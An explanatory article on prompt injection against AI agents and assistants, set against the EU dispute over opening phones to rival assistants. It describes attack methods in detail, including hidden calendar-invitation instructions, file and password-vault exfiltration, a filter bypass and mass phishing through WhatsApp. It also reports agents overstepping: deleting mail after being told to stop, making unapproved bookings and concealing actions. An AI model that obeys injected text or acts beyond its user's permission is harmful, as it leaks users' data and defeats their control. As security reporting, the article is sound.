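# Prompt injection against AI agents with access to files, passwords and photos: the published demonstrations and what they mean for phone and computer assistants

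## Prompt injection and device-level assistants

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading information and using tools to act for a user. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in text the agent reads, such as an email, a calendar invitation or a web page, and the model follows it as though the user had given it. If the agent then pursues the attacker's goal with the user's permissions, the attacker has hijacked it.

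Prompt injection got its name in 2022, when most language models did little more than answer in a chat window. Companies have since connected them to mailboxes, files, photos and saved passwords. Some now run as device-level assistants, which have operating-system access to data and controls across many apps. Examples are Apple's Siri AI and Google's Gemini on Android. In June 2026 Apple announced that Siri AI would not reach iPhones in the European Union at launch. Scientific American reported in *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* that Apple cited security researchers and argued that the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, would force it to give rival assistants the same deep access.

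### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents follow the same basic pattern. The software around the model first assembles a prompt, which is the complete text given to the model. It contains standing instructions from the developer, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then writes either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to open a file. The model cannot open anything itself, so the surrounding software carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and sends it all back to the model, which again writes an answer or a tool request. One request from a user can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

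Apple's June demonstration of Siri AI shows roughly what this looks like on a phone. A presenter asked for the World Cup schedule and then for a watch party around one match. Siri fetched the schedule from the internet, suggested dishes from the two countries, searched the user's message history for a mention of coconut cookies, drafted an invitation with the menu and prepared to send it to a group chat. The user never touched an app. Siri read material that came from outside, certainly the schedule and quite possibly the messages.

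### Why instructions and data end up in one stream

The important step for security is when the software adds a tool's result to the prompt, which can put a stranger's email in the same text as the user's request. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes this as combining trusted instructions and outside data into a "unified input", and attributes hijacking to the lack of separation between them.

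Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older problem that programmers have largely solved. In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page, and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and pass the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs that text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this fix does not work for language models. A database processes instructions and data differently, whereas a language model has only a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) from which it predicts the next one. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind that SQL injection has.

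Developers label the parts of a prompt. Each item in a Codex prompt has a role, and the system and developer roles take priority over the user role. Some models have a separate role for tool output, and training is supposed to teach them to use that output without ever following instructions in it. However, the labels are tokens in the same stream as the rest of the prompt, and nothing outside the model enforces them.

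In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tried to measure how much weight models give the role labels. They built probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate which role the model assigns to each token. They trained the probes on identical passages wrapped in different labels, so that a probe could learn only the effect of the label. Then they took text written in the style of a user's request and labelled it as tool output. In three of the models they examined, the probes still gave it a 79 to 88 percent probability of being user text, so style had outweighed the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70 percent of the time where it was highest. This last result is a correlation, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that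 the labels work as a boundary.

Models do not obey every command they come across. When the same team hid a plain order in a web page, telling models to upload a file of secrets, all but one of the models tested complied in at most 2 percent of attempts, and the exception complied in 26 percent. It is an open question whether models resist because they recognise the page as outside material or only because they have learned what common attacks look like. If they recognise it as outside material, they should ignore any command in it, however it is worded. If they have only learned common attacks, they will miss unfamiliar ones. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences rest mostly on such learned patterns.

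### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the system in their own session. For example, someone might tell a shop's customer-service bot to disregard its developer's rules and print its confidential instructions.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker leaves an instruction where a model may read it on another person's behalf. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* in February 2023. They noted that earlier discussion of prompt injection had assumed the attacker was the user. They showed that invisible text on a web page could steer the Bing chat assistant when it read the page from a browser sidebar. An attacker could also send the instruction by email or plant it in public code that a programming assistant would later read. The researchers likened processing such text to running unknown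 code. Among future threats, they listed an attack on personal assistants that read an email containing instructions, then fetch personal data and send emails as instructed.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleading the model by placing instructions in the conversation. The indirect form, in which those instructions arrive in content the assistant reads, matters most for a personal assistant, because its owner has no reason to attack it but many other people can send the owner email.

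### A meeting invitation, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant to move Thursday's budget meeting to the following week. The assistant has permission to read and change the calendar, search files and send email.

1. The software puts the request into the prompt, together with the list of tools.
2. The model asks for the calendar entry. The software fetches it and adds it to the prompt. The description field, which the sender of the invitation wrote, contains an agenda and, below it, a sentence telling assistants to forward the latest budget draft to a certain address before changing the time.
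3. The model reads the lengthened prompt, which now contains two tasks. CAISI's terms for them are the user task (move the meeting) and the injection task (forward the document). If the model disregards the injection task, it looks for a free slot and the attack has failed.
4. If it does not, it asks for a file search. The software runs the search and adds the result. The model then asks to send an email with the draft attached, and the software sends it.
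5. The model moves the meeting and reports that it has done so.

The user sees the result they asked for. This would count as a zero-click attack because they clicked on nothing, although it did depend on the user asking the assistant for something in step 1.

Ordinary app permissions do not help at any step of this attack. When an app first tries to read the calendar, the phone asks the owner for permission, and afterwards it checks only that the app still has that permission. The assistant is allowed to read the calendar, search the files and send mail, so it passes every check. The operating system can identify which program is acting but not whose instructions it is following. A malicious app would have needed its own permissions to reach the budget draft, but the author of the invitation needed none. Encryption does not help either, because the assistant has to read the decrypted text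 to do its job.

Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker the agent's tools directly. In an example from OpenAI, an email misleads an agent into looking for bank statements in a mailbox that the user had opened to it for a task. Withholding a permission altogether does work, but the user loses the function too. An assistant that cannot send anything cannot forward a budget to an attacker or send the user's own messages.

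In Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026), a journalist tried an attack much like the meeting example at home. The journalist installed OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to mail, files and messaging services, on a spare computer with a throwaway mailbox and fake documents. OpenClaw was set to summarise unread mail every five minutes. The journalist then sent an email from an address unfamiliar to the agent, asking for bank details. The model, a small version of Qwen3, searched the documents folder, picked out a fake bank statement and mailed it back. Because the task ran on a schedule, this required no new request from the user. GPT-4o mini complied just as readily, while GPT-5 Nano read the financial documents but asked for confirmation before going further. These were small, cheap models in a home-made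 set-up, so the test does not show how often a commercial assistant would fail. It does show that an attacker need not know much, since the model found the bank statement even though the email named no file and gave no commands.

### What a device-level assistant can do that a chatbot cannot

A chatbot in a browser tab sees what the user gives it and returns text. If the input misleads it, the user gets a misleading answer but still decides what to do about it. A device-level assistant lacks much of this protection. The user can call it up over whatever app is open, so it regularly encounters other people's text. It can also read across apps and draw on sensors such as the microphone or the location receiver. Siri AI, for instance, combines an index of the user's content with whatever is on the screen. In the meeting example, this access is how an invitation in one app could lead the assistant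 to a document in another.

A device-level assistant can also act inside apps, so misleading text can lead it to send an email. Some assistants also work in the background. dpa-AFX's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent Muse In UK* (2026) reports that Muse, Meta's personal agent, keeps working after the user closes the app and returns when it needs approval for an important step, such as sending an email or making a purchase. Users have fewer chances to notice a problem when an agent works in the background, so they rely more on those approval requests to catch it.

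Muse and its OpenAI counterpart, Dots, are only partly device-level assistants, because each runs on a virtual computer in the cloud and reaches most of the user's information through connected accounts. Their access is still broad. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026), Dots can connect to more than 10,000 plug-ins and services, including Gmail and Google Drive, and can sign in to websites with passwords saved in services such as 1Password.

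Many people already use such agents. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people had started using Muse since early September, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. Internal data from the first weeks showed fewer regular users, with just over 3 million people giving the agent at least one prompt a week, according to The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. OpenAI opened Dots to ChatGPT Plus customers in December 2026. The company's more than 100 million paying subscribers are only a rough upper limit on the number of Dots users, because the share who use it is unknown.

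### Hijacked agents and agents that overstep

Agents also do things their users never agreed to when no attacker is involved. In the best-known case, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected OpenClaw to her mailbox in February 2026. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It began clearing out old mail anyway, and continued while she repeatedly told it to stop. Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the instruction got lost in the process, according to her explanation as reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog (2026). Models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a prompt grows too long, agent software replaces it with a shorter version, a technique Bolin also describes in Codex. The model no longer receives anything the shorter version leaves out.

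Accounts of the damage differ. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) records hundreds of deleted emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent attempted to delete them. Neither mentions an outsider. The agent overstepped its instructions, which is a different failure from prompt injection, although Yue, like a hijacking victim, had not consented to what it did.

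Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, published in November 2026, drew on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees. One employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Another said she had received a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service that she had not knowingly connected to Muse. Reuters then ran tests with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit, and found that on Android, Muse could read Signal messages through its permission to see notifications. The same request failed on an iPhone. Meta called the cases isolated incidents and said that Muse reaches other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant.

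An agent that oversteps does so by accident, with trivial or serious results, whereas a hijacker chooses the target and can reword the message until something works. Better memory for instructions might have saved Yue's inbox, but it would not stop a well-written malicious invitation. Each problem can also make the other worse. For example, once an agent reads Signal notifications that its owner never meant it to see, anyone who can send the owner a Signal message can put text in front of the model.

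## Who says what about opening phones to rival assistants

Siri AI is a built-in assistant, supplied by the company that controls the operating system. A rival assistant comes from another company that wants the same access to that system. Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) covers this situation when the operating system belongs to a gatekeeper, a large company that the European Commission has designated because other businesses rely on its platform to reach customers. According to the Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*, a gatekeeper must let other companies use the same operating-system features that its own services use.

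Apple and the Commission disagree about what this requires when the feature is an agent that can read someone's messages and operate their apps. In early November 2026 they were still in talks, and Apple had given no launch date for EU iPhones, according to *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*, a report on the German site iphone-ticker.

### The platform owners

Apple published *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) on 8 June, the day it presented the new assistant. Apple wrote that EU regulators read the DMA as giving any AI system nearly unlimited access to a user's device and the ability to act without the user's continuing oversight. Under that reading, a rival could read and send messages, make purchases, open files and operate any app. Apple added that security researchers had already shown that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal personal data, such as passwords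 and photos, and to alter files and account settings permanently without consent. It said the risks were growing as the systems became more capable.

The claim about researchers is the only evidence of danger that Apple offers there, and Apple names no researcher, product or test. The claim is about AI systems in general, including Siri AI, so even if it is entirely true, it is a reason to worry about every assistant with deep access. Apple's case for holding back rivals also depends on other companies' assistants being easier to hijack than its own or doing more harm once hijacked.

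Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, described a different danger to the French site Numerama, saying a third party could read all of a user's messages, delete photos and act inside apps without the user knowing. Apple suggested that advertisers would use AI to get at the messages and other data that Siri AI indexes if the EU forced the company to open access. Nick Heer's post on his weblog Pixel Envy, *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, reproduces the main passage in translation.

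Here the threat comes from a greedy or careless company, whereas in a prompt injection attack an outsider tricks an honest company's model. Vetting, contracts and privacy law can restrain a dishonest provider, but they do much less about a malicious calendar invitation. Apple says it handles requests too complex for the phone on servers that keep no user data and that outside researchers can inspect, Scientific American reported. This protects users from a prying provider but does not stop a model from following an instruction in an email.

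Apple had already made a similar case on Google's behalf. In spring 2026 the Commission asked for comments on draft measures that would let rival assistants act inside Android apps, for example to send emails or order food. MacRumors' *Apple Defends Google Against EU Proposal to Give AI Rivals Access* (2026) quotes Apple's submission, in which the company warned of "profound risks for user privacy, security, and safety". Apple also objected that the Commission, after less than three months of work, was overriding the judgment of Google's engineers on AI systems whose behaviour is still unpredictable. It said the only goal it could find in the draft was "open and unfettered access". Apple acknowledged that, as a maker of operating systems, it has an interest in the outcome.

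The European Commission adopted its final Android decision on 16 July, covering 11 features relevant to AI services, according to its *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, replied the same day in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*. He wrote that AI assistants already use Android's capabilities safely because phone makers help to vet them, and that the ruling would give outside apps powerful permissions without that check. This is more specific than Apple's argument because it identifies a safeguard that opening phones would remove. How much the vetting protects users depends on whether phone makers can spot an assistant that is easy to hijack, and Walker offers no evidence on that.

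Sameer Samat, who runs Android at Google, argued on X that the Commission was on the wrong track and that users can already switch assistants, Eadicicco reports in *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU*. Android does have a setting for the default assistant, but Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank, says that reading on-screen context and taking actions inside apps are reserved for Gemini. If Bruegel is right, a user who switches gets a less capable assistant.

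The most developed version of the security case comes from outside the companies, in *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026). Năsulea and Năsulea wrote it for EPICENTER, a network of twelve European think tanks that promotes "the principles of a free society". The paper appeared in April, while the Commission was still drafting its measures, and makes three main arguments about security.

- **Phones limit the damage from any one compromised program, and deep access weakens that protection.** The authors point to CrowdStrike, a vetted security company whose faulty update in 2024 caused computer failures around the world. The DMA, they argue, would give similarly deep access to companies with weaker security practices. The comparison is loose, because CrowdStrike's software ran in the core of the operating system and an assistant that reads the screen does not. It is also awkward for Google's argument,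 since CrowdStrike was exactly the kind of supplier that passes vetting.
- **EU law contradicts itself.** The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on product security, follows the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access it needs. The DMA demands access equal to Gemini's. Năsulea and Năsulea call the two irreconcilable, which seems too strong, because an assistant that moves meetings needs the calendar whoever made it. But they have found a real weakness in equal access as a standard. If Google gives Gemini more than it needs, every rival can claim the same excess.
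- **Nobody can fully specify in advance what an AI agent will do.** Earlier DMA orders dealt with things like Bluetooth, where engineers can check a product against a fixed standard. Access rights written for the assistants of 2026 will pass to the more autonomous agents of 2028, and the law has no automatic way to revise them. The authors name prompt injection as the attack that makes this dangerous.

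They propose ordinary access for all apps and deeper access for certified ones, which users could grant or refuse, rather than keeping phones closed. Dirk Auer of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) likewise blames the Commission's uncompromising reading of the DMA rather than the law itself. He warns in ICLE's *EU's Android AI Mandate Could Leave Europeans With Less Choice* (2026) that the Android order could leave Europeans with fewer assistants. Siri AI's absence from EU iPhones is consistent with that prediction.

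### The Commission's reply

On 9 June, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that the decision to withhold Siri AI was "Apple's and Apple's only". Landauro (2026), in *Apple failed to make its AI tool to comply to EU regulations*, also quotes him as saying that Apple had been "simply unable" to develop a way of connecting rivals that met essential EU privacy and security standards.

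Regnier said Apple had instead asked for an 18-month exemption. The Associated Press (2026) reported that granting it would have denied agents other than Siri AI an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users, and that Regnier compared the request to a driver asking the police for an exemption from the speed limit.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Regnier's "exemption" is the same plan that Apple calls a gradual rollout. Apple says it offered to launch Siri AI at once and phase in access for rivals over 18 months, through an intermediary it designed. The developer Michael Tsai (2026) concludes in *No Siri AI in EU*, a running, annotated collection of reactions, that the Commission turned down a promise of future openness. Tsai also notes that Apple never explicitly said the Commission had rejected the intermediary itself.

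Apple and the Commission disagree about how detailed Apple's proposal was. Apple says it gave regulators a technical proposal six months earlier, but an unnamed Commission official told the Financial Times that there were no details beyond the general concept. The Apple commentator John Gruber (2026) finds Apple more credible because it spoke on the record. That is a weak reason to believe one side over the other, and Gruber concedes that the details of the proposal are unknown.

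The more important disagreement is about safeguards. Apple says it would have to open the iPhone "without the essential protections" that keep users safe. A Commission spokesperson told Eadicicco that gatekeepers may put appropriate privacy, security and integrity safeguards in place. MLex reported that Rita Wezembeek, a director in the Commission's digital directorate, has also dismissed the companies' security objections, saying that safeguards exist. The law partly supports the Commission. Bologa (2026), in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door*, notes that Article 6(7) allows measures to protect the system's integrity, but only if they are justified, strictly necessary and proportionate.

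Apple says regulators want "nearly unlimited access", but the Commission does not accept that description. Apple does have some grounds for expecting broad demands. Gruber points out that the Commission wants Android to let rival assistants run in the background without restriction, and he doubts that Apple would ever accept this on the iPhone.

### The critics outside the Commission

The competition argument is that most people carry one phone, so whoever controls its operating system controls which assistants can compete on it. Bruegel adds that AI services, like search engines, improve with use, so an early lead can grow quickly and become hard to reverse. Critics therefore object strongly to an 18-month delay. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues that privileged access during that time would have given Apple a decisive head start, and accuses the company of using consumer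 protection as a pretext.

George Colville of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly power, argues most fully that Google and Apple use privacy and security language to shield their closed platforms. *Google and Apple's Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-in on Security and Privacy* (Colville, 2026) describes a Brussels conference at which Apple called the draft Android measures "a privacy and security disaster". Colville attributes Apple's defence of its competitor to both companies' fear of losing control over those platforms.

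Colville says that Apple did not explain why it permits other companies' AI systems on the Mac, why the same concerns do not apply to Siri AI, or why iOS could not let users decide which apps and data each assistant may reach. The question about Siri AI is the most damaging, because Apple's argument depends on an answer that its statement does not give. The suggestion about user controls is less conclusive, because narrower permissions would limit what a hijacked assistant could reach but would not make it harder to hijack.

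Colville accepts that a more open system gives bad or negligent companies more opportunities, but thinks the platform owners overstate the risk, because desktop systems have let outside software extend them for decades without a systemic breakdown, while Apple's and Google's closed app stores have repeatedly let in spyware. The app-store record does show that a closed system can still be unsafe. The desktop record is weaker evidence, since almost all of it predates agents that read strangers' text and act on it. Năsulea and Năsulea would add that engineers designed phones specifically to avoid the persistent weaknesses of desktop computers.

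Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, told Eadicicco that people should take the companies' arguments "with a grain of salt" and check whether the companies had cared about privacy before a decision went against them. But she also warned that without proper protections, deeper access could let apps siphon information from phones unnoticed.

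Amy Worrall, a commentator whom Tsai quotes, makes a different argument, which doesn't depend on whether Apple is sincere. She thinks the EU starts from the principle that a gatekeeper cannot treat itself as inherently more trustworthy than any other company. If Apple's AI may read a user's data, Apple may not decide for that user that no other company's AI can. This is Worrall's interpretation, not the Commission's wording, but it fits a law built on equal access. Under this principle, the choice would belong to the user even if Apple were more trustworthy.

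Tsai also points out that iPhone users can already install apps that handle their passwords, photos, calendars or mail, and that those apps can include AI. A mail app with a built-in model logs in to the user's mail server directly, which Tsai considers more access than searching messages already stored on the phone. On this view, Apple is only making it more laborious for competitors to give AI access to personal data, not preventing it. The comparison works well for mail and calendars, but less well for iMessage, an exception Tsai mentions, and for operating other companies' apps, which Apple says accounts for much of the danger.

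### The Mac

Siri AI has been available on the Mac in the EU since September. Lefebvre (2026) explains in *Siri AI en Europe* that the Commission has not designated macOS under the DMA, so Apple can offer its assistant there without giving rivals equal access. The same applies to visionOS, the system on Apple's headset. The Apple Watch does not have Siri AI in the EU because the watch version needs a paired iPhone running Siri AI.

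Critics say the Mac undermines the security argument. Other companies' agents already run on it, and Colville writes that people connect coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to millions of desktop systems every week. Heer writes in Pixel Envy that Apple's concern about outside AI "rings a little hollow" when the company is shipping Siri AI on a relatively unrestricted system.

The example shows that Apple does not regard Siri AI as too dangerous for Europeans and that it accepts rival agents on a computer that may hold the same mail and photos as the owner's phone. It does not show that those agents are safe. A defender of Apple could say that the Mac has always been the riskier device and that its openness is no reason to weaken the phone's protections. Settling this would require evidence of what happens to people who run agents on their Macs, and neither side has presented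 any.

In November Apple also gave app developers a preview of tools for connecting their apps to Siri AI. The tools let the built-in assistant do more and connect it to more outside software. They give rival assistants no new access to iOS, as *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet* points out.

### Those who see the risk in every assistant

Some researchers and policy writers think the platform owners are right about the danger but wrong to attribute it to their competitors. Michael Bargury is co-founder and chief technology officer of Zenity, an Israeli company that sells security for AI agents. In August 2026 Zenity presented attacks on five AI agents that work in web browsers, all of which had weaknesses: Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. The attacks used instructions hidden in material such as emails and calendar invitations.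 The same company makes the browser and the agent in every case except Claude, which runs in Google's browser.

"This is not a bug we can patch away," Bargury said, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*. The summary of the talk *PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026) explains that companies made agents useful by removing barriers browsers had relied on for decades, and now depend mainly on training the model to behave. Bargury calls the results "design choices, not vulnerabilities". Bargury was discussing browsers, not EU rules for phones, so the remarks apply to phone assistants only as far as they work in the same way.

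Others had made the point about Siri. In March 2025, when Apple delayed an earlier version of these features, Willison guessed that security might be the reason. Willison called an assistant that reads private data, calls tools and processes text from untrusted strangers "the worst possible combination" for prompt injection. Scientific American raised the same concern about the version Apple announced in June 2026, which no independent researchers had yet tested in the wild. The magazine also repeated a Bloomberg report that Siri AI's largest model derives from Google's Gemini. If that is right, there is no clear line between Apple's models and its competitors'.

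In December 2026, Anda Bologa agreed with Colville that incumbents profit from portraying openness as dangerous and that regulators should test their claims. But Bologa argued that such a test must be able to uphold an objection as well as reject it, because a company's commercial interest doesn't determine whether a protection is real. Bologa would put Google's own assistant through the same tests as its rivals.

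Bologa also sees privacy arguments on both sides. A rival might process more data on the device or collect less of it, which would help users who distrust the phone maker. But choosing a rival lets another company handle private information and act in the user's name. Bologa mentions a researcher who reported in *Nature* that ChatGPT had sent emails from the researcher's account after being told only to "continue". The agent overstepped rather than being hijacked, but the case shows that a general permission may be a poor guide to what a user wants.

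Bargury and Bologa agree less than they seem to. Bologa assumes that good tests and access conditions can separate acceptable assistants from unacceptable ones. If Bargury is right that the weakness is inherent, every assistant might fail a demanding test, including Gemini and Siri. Equal treatment would then be a reason to restrict the built-in assistants too, which neither Apple nor the Commission has proposed.

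### Two charges of marketing

Critics accuse the platform owners of exaggerating the danger to keep rivals out, and some circumstantial evidence supports them. Apple called for the repeal of the DMA in 2025 and then challenged it in court. BEUC points out that Apple withheld live translation on AirPods from the EU, blaming the same law, and released it there a few months later. In June 2026 Apple promised to keep working on bringing Siri AI to EU phones, but told Numerama that none of its engineers was working on opening Siri AI to competitors. Tsai finds this hard to reconcile with a company trying to meet its own professed standards.

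All of this is relevant to Apple's motives and how it uses the research, but not to whether the attacks work. Apple did not carry out the demonstrations it alluded to.

The other charge is that security firms have a reason to exaggerate the dangers they demonstrate, because they sell protection against them. Zenity announced $125 million in new funding in the week of its August presentation. It gave the attacks a brand name, PleaseFix, and first announced them in a March press release that called the weakness inherent in AI agents. Zenity's own account of the conference covers its research, its funding and the talks at its booth.

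That is a good reason to examine what each demonstration required and how often it worked, but not to dismiss the demonstrations, because other people can check a working attack. Zenity reported its findings to all five companies before publishing. Some issued fixes, which they probably would not have done if the findings were made up, while others said the behaviour was intended.

The charge that Apple is exploiting security research for commercial ends is separate from the charge that security firms overstate the danger, and combining them leads to mistakes. The research may be sound even if Apple is exploiting it, and a firm may overstate a danger without caring who is allowed onto the iPhone. Zenity's results, for example, are as embarrassing for Google as for the companies that want access to Google's phones.

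### Where the positions part

Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that prompt injection exists, but the participants make different, often unstated, assumptions about the following questions.

1. **Have attackers made assistants hand over files, passwords and photos, and on whose products?** Apple's statement depends on this, although it cites no examples.
2. **Are the phone makers' own assistants safer?** Apple and Google need the answer to be yes if hijacking is to count against rivals in particular. Bargury's results on browsers suggest that it may be no.
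3. **What does an independent agent add when it operates a phone?** Walker and Joswiak expect serious new dangers from outside companies. Tsai thinks that ordinary apps already have much of the access in question.
4. **Does the danger grow with the permissions granted?** Năsulea and Năsulea build their case on this. Colville's proposal for finer user controls also assumes that narrower access is safer.
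5. **How well do present defences hold?** Bologa's approach requires defences good enough for some assistants to pass a fair test, and Bargury doubts that training a model to behave can provide them.
6. **Do the demonstrations predict real attacks?** Apple says the risks are already increasing in frequency. Colville expects phones to follow the desktop, where openness brought problems but no general collapse.
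7. **Does the risk justify keeping rival assistants out?** The answer depends partly on the other six, and partly on how much security a person would give up for a choice of assistant.

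## Have assistants been made to hand over files, passwords and photos?

Apple cited no research for its claim about stolen passwords and photos and altered files and settings, so the only way to check it is to compare each part with published demonstrations. The dates matter because Apple wrote this on 8 June 2026, before some of the most striking work came out that August.

Most of the demonstrations involve browsers and office software on computers. The researchers attacked their own test accounts and often needed a lot of trial and error. These demonstrations show that an attack on a particular product is possible, but not how often it would work or whether it has happened to anyone.

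### Files on the user's computer

Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in agent that reads pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms. Like other browsers, Comet can display files from the computer's disk if the user enters an address beginning with "file://". Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* reports that the agent would open such addresses when its user asked, and describes how the researchers got it to do the same on a stranger's instructions.

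The attack started with a Google Calendar invitation to a job interview. The visible part contained names, an agenda and a time. After a long run of blank lines, the invitation also contained text that imitated a clickable button, and a note in the format that Comet's software uses for its internal reminders. According to the note, the normal button for accepting the meeting was broken.

The user only had to ask Comet to accept the meeting. The agent followed the fake button to the researchers' website, where further instructions, in Hebrew, presented the next steps as a treasure hunt through the computer's folders. Comet browsed the disk, opened a file of dummy credentials and copied its contents into a web address on the researchers' server. Loading that address sent the credentials to the researchers, because a server can log every address requested from it.

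Zenity calls this a zero-click attack, although the user had to ask Comet to deal with the invitation. In one version, Comet displayed a warning only after the data had been sent, and in another, which ran in the background, it displayed no warning. The attack took less than a minute, according to Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser*, a shorter post for a business audience. Preparing it took longer, since the researchers kept rewriting the invitation until it worked reliably with many different requests. A real attacker could also practise on their own accounts and send the victim only the finished version.

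Zenity reported the problem on 22 October 2025. Perplexity reproduced it, classed it as critical and, on 23 January 2026, issued a fix meant to stop the agent from opening file addresses whatever its prompt contained. Four days later Zenity got round the fix with a variant of the address that asks the browser to show a page's source code. Perplexity issued a second fix on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed two days later that it worked. Zenity Labs published the findings on 3 March. *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, Zenity's overview of all its browser work, describes a further bypass, in which the researchers added an ending to the address to get past the filter.

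In January 2026 Willison described how PromptArmor, a security company, got files out of Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files. Cowork could contact only approved internet addresses, but these included Anthropic's own service. PromptArmor's injected instructions therefore included the key to an attacker's Anthropic account, and the agent uploaded the files it could see to that account.

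### Passwords in an unlocked vault

Comet opened a file of made-up passwords, but careful people keep their passwords in a password manager such as 1Password. In September 2025 Perplexity announced a partnership with 1Password, whose browser extension helps Comet users log in to websites. Zenity Labs' companion report, also titled *PerplexedBrowser*, describes how the researchers targeted 1Password with a similar invitation.

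To sign in on a new device, a 1Password customer needs both the account password and a Secret Key. This is good protection against an outsider who has stolen a password, but it didn't help here because the agent was working in the browser of someone who had already signed in. In the set-up Zenity tested, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and automatically signed the browser in to 1Password's website.

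The user again asked Comet to handle a meeting. The agent went to the 1Password site, searched for a stored login, revealed the password and sent it with the username to the researchers' server. It then returned to the calendar and reported that it had finished.

In a longer version of the attack, the agent changed the password of the 1Password account itself. The extension filled in the old password, and the injected instructions supplied a new one. The agent then collected the account's email address and Secret Key from the recovery document that 1Password offers after a password change. With those and the new password, an attacker could lock the owner out and read everything in the vault.

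Both versions needed the extension to be installed and unlocked. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, would have stopped the attacker from signing in afterwards. The agent could still have read out stored logins one by one, because the vault was already open.

Zenity told both companies on 3 November 2025. 1Password concluded that its product had no vulnerability, which is defensible, because the attack broke none of its encryption and the agent used the site just as the owner would. It still published an advisory on 30 January 2026 and introduced options that let customers turn off automatic sign-in to the website and make the extension ask before it fills in a password, in a pop-up that the agent cannot see. By 13 February Perplexity had improved its detection of such attacks, made the agent ask for confirmation more often and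 added a setting that bars the agent from sites the user lists.

Zenity says that either barring the agent from 1Password or turning on both of 1Password's options would have prevented the whole attack. But users had to change these settings themselves, and if they installed both products and kept the defaults, the vault still signed the agent in.

*Nothing to See Here* (Padilla Soqui, August 2026) describes an email disguised as a routine company backup request. It led an agent connected to Google's Antigravity platform to search for private keys, which programmers use instead of passwords to log in to servers. The user approved the theft, but only because the hijacked agent had concealed what it was doing.

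### Why the wall between websites does not stop an agent

The browser attacks that Zenity presented at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas in August 2026 came from a study that found more than 20 security issues, according to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*. Many of these issues depended on an agent carrying instructions from one website to another, which browsers are supposed to prevent.

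Since the mid-1990s, browsers have enforced the same-origin policy, which prevents code from one site from reading pages from another. A malicious page in one tab therefore cannot read the email open in the next. Developers later added protections against cross-site request forgery, a related attack in which a malicious page gets the browser to send a request to a site where the user is logged in, such as a bank.

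The policy restricts the code that a page runs, but a page can influence an agent with ordinary text. The agent reads the text as part of its prompt, then moves to another tab and clicks there as the user. No code crosses between the sites, and the second site cannot distinguish this from a normal visit by its customer or detect that text on another page prompted it. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* compares this to a return of cross-site request forgery, except that the attacker no longer needs to trick the browser, because the agent's job is to act for the user on every site.

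### WhatsApp messages and an Amazon order

Zenity tested this on Atlas, a browser that OpenAI launched in October 2025. Atlas was a harder target than Comet because its agent could not open local files and several filters examined what the agent read. Zenity considered Atlas the best protected of the browsers it tested.

The researchers planted a comment under a popular post on X. When a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread, the comment led the agent to a site the researchers had built. The site presented the real WhatsApp as a mock version and listed a few tasks to complete there as part of signing up. Atlas opened the user's logged-in WhatsApp session, read the contact list and sent a phishing message to everyone on it.

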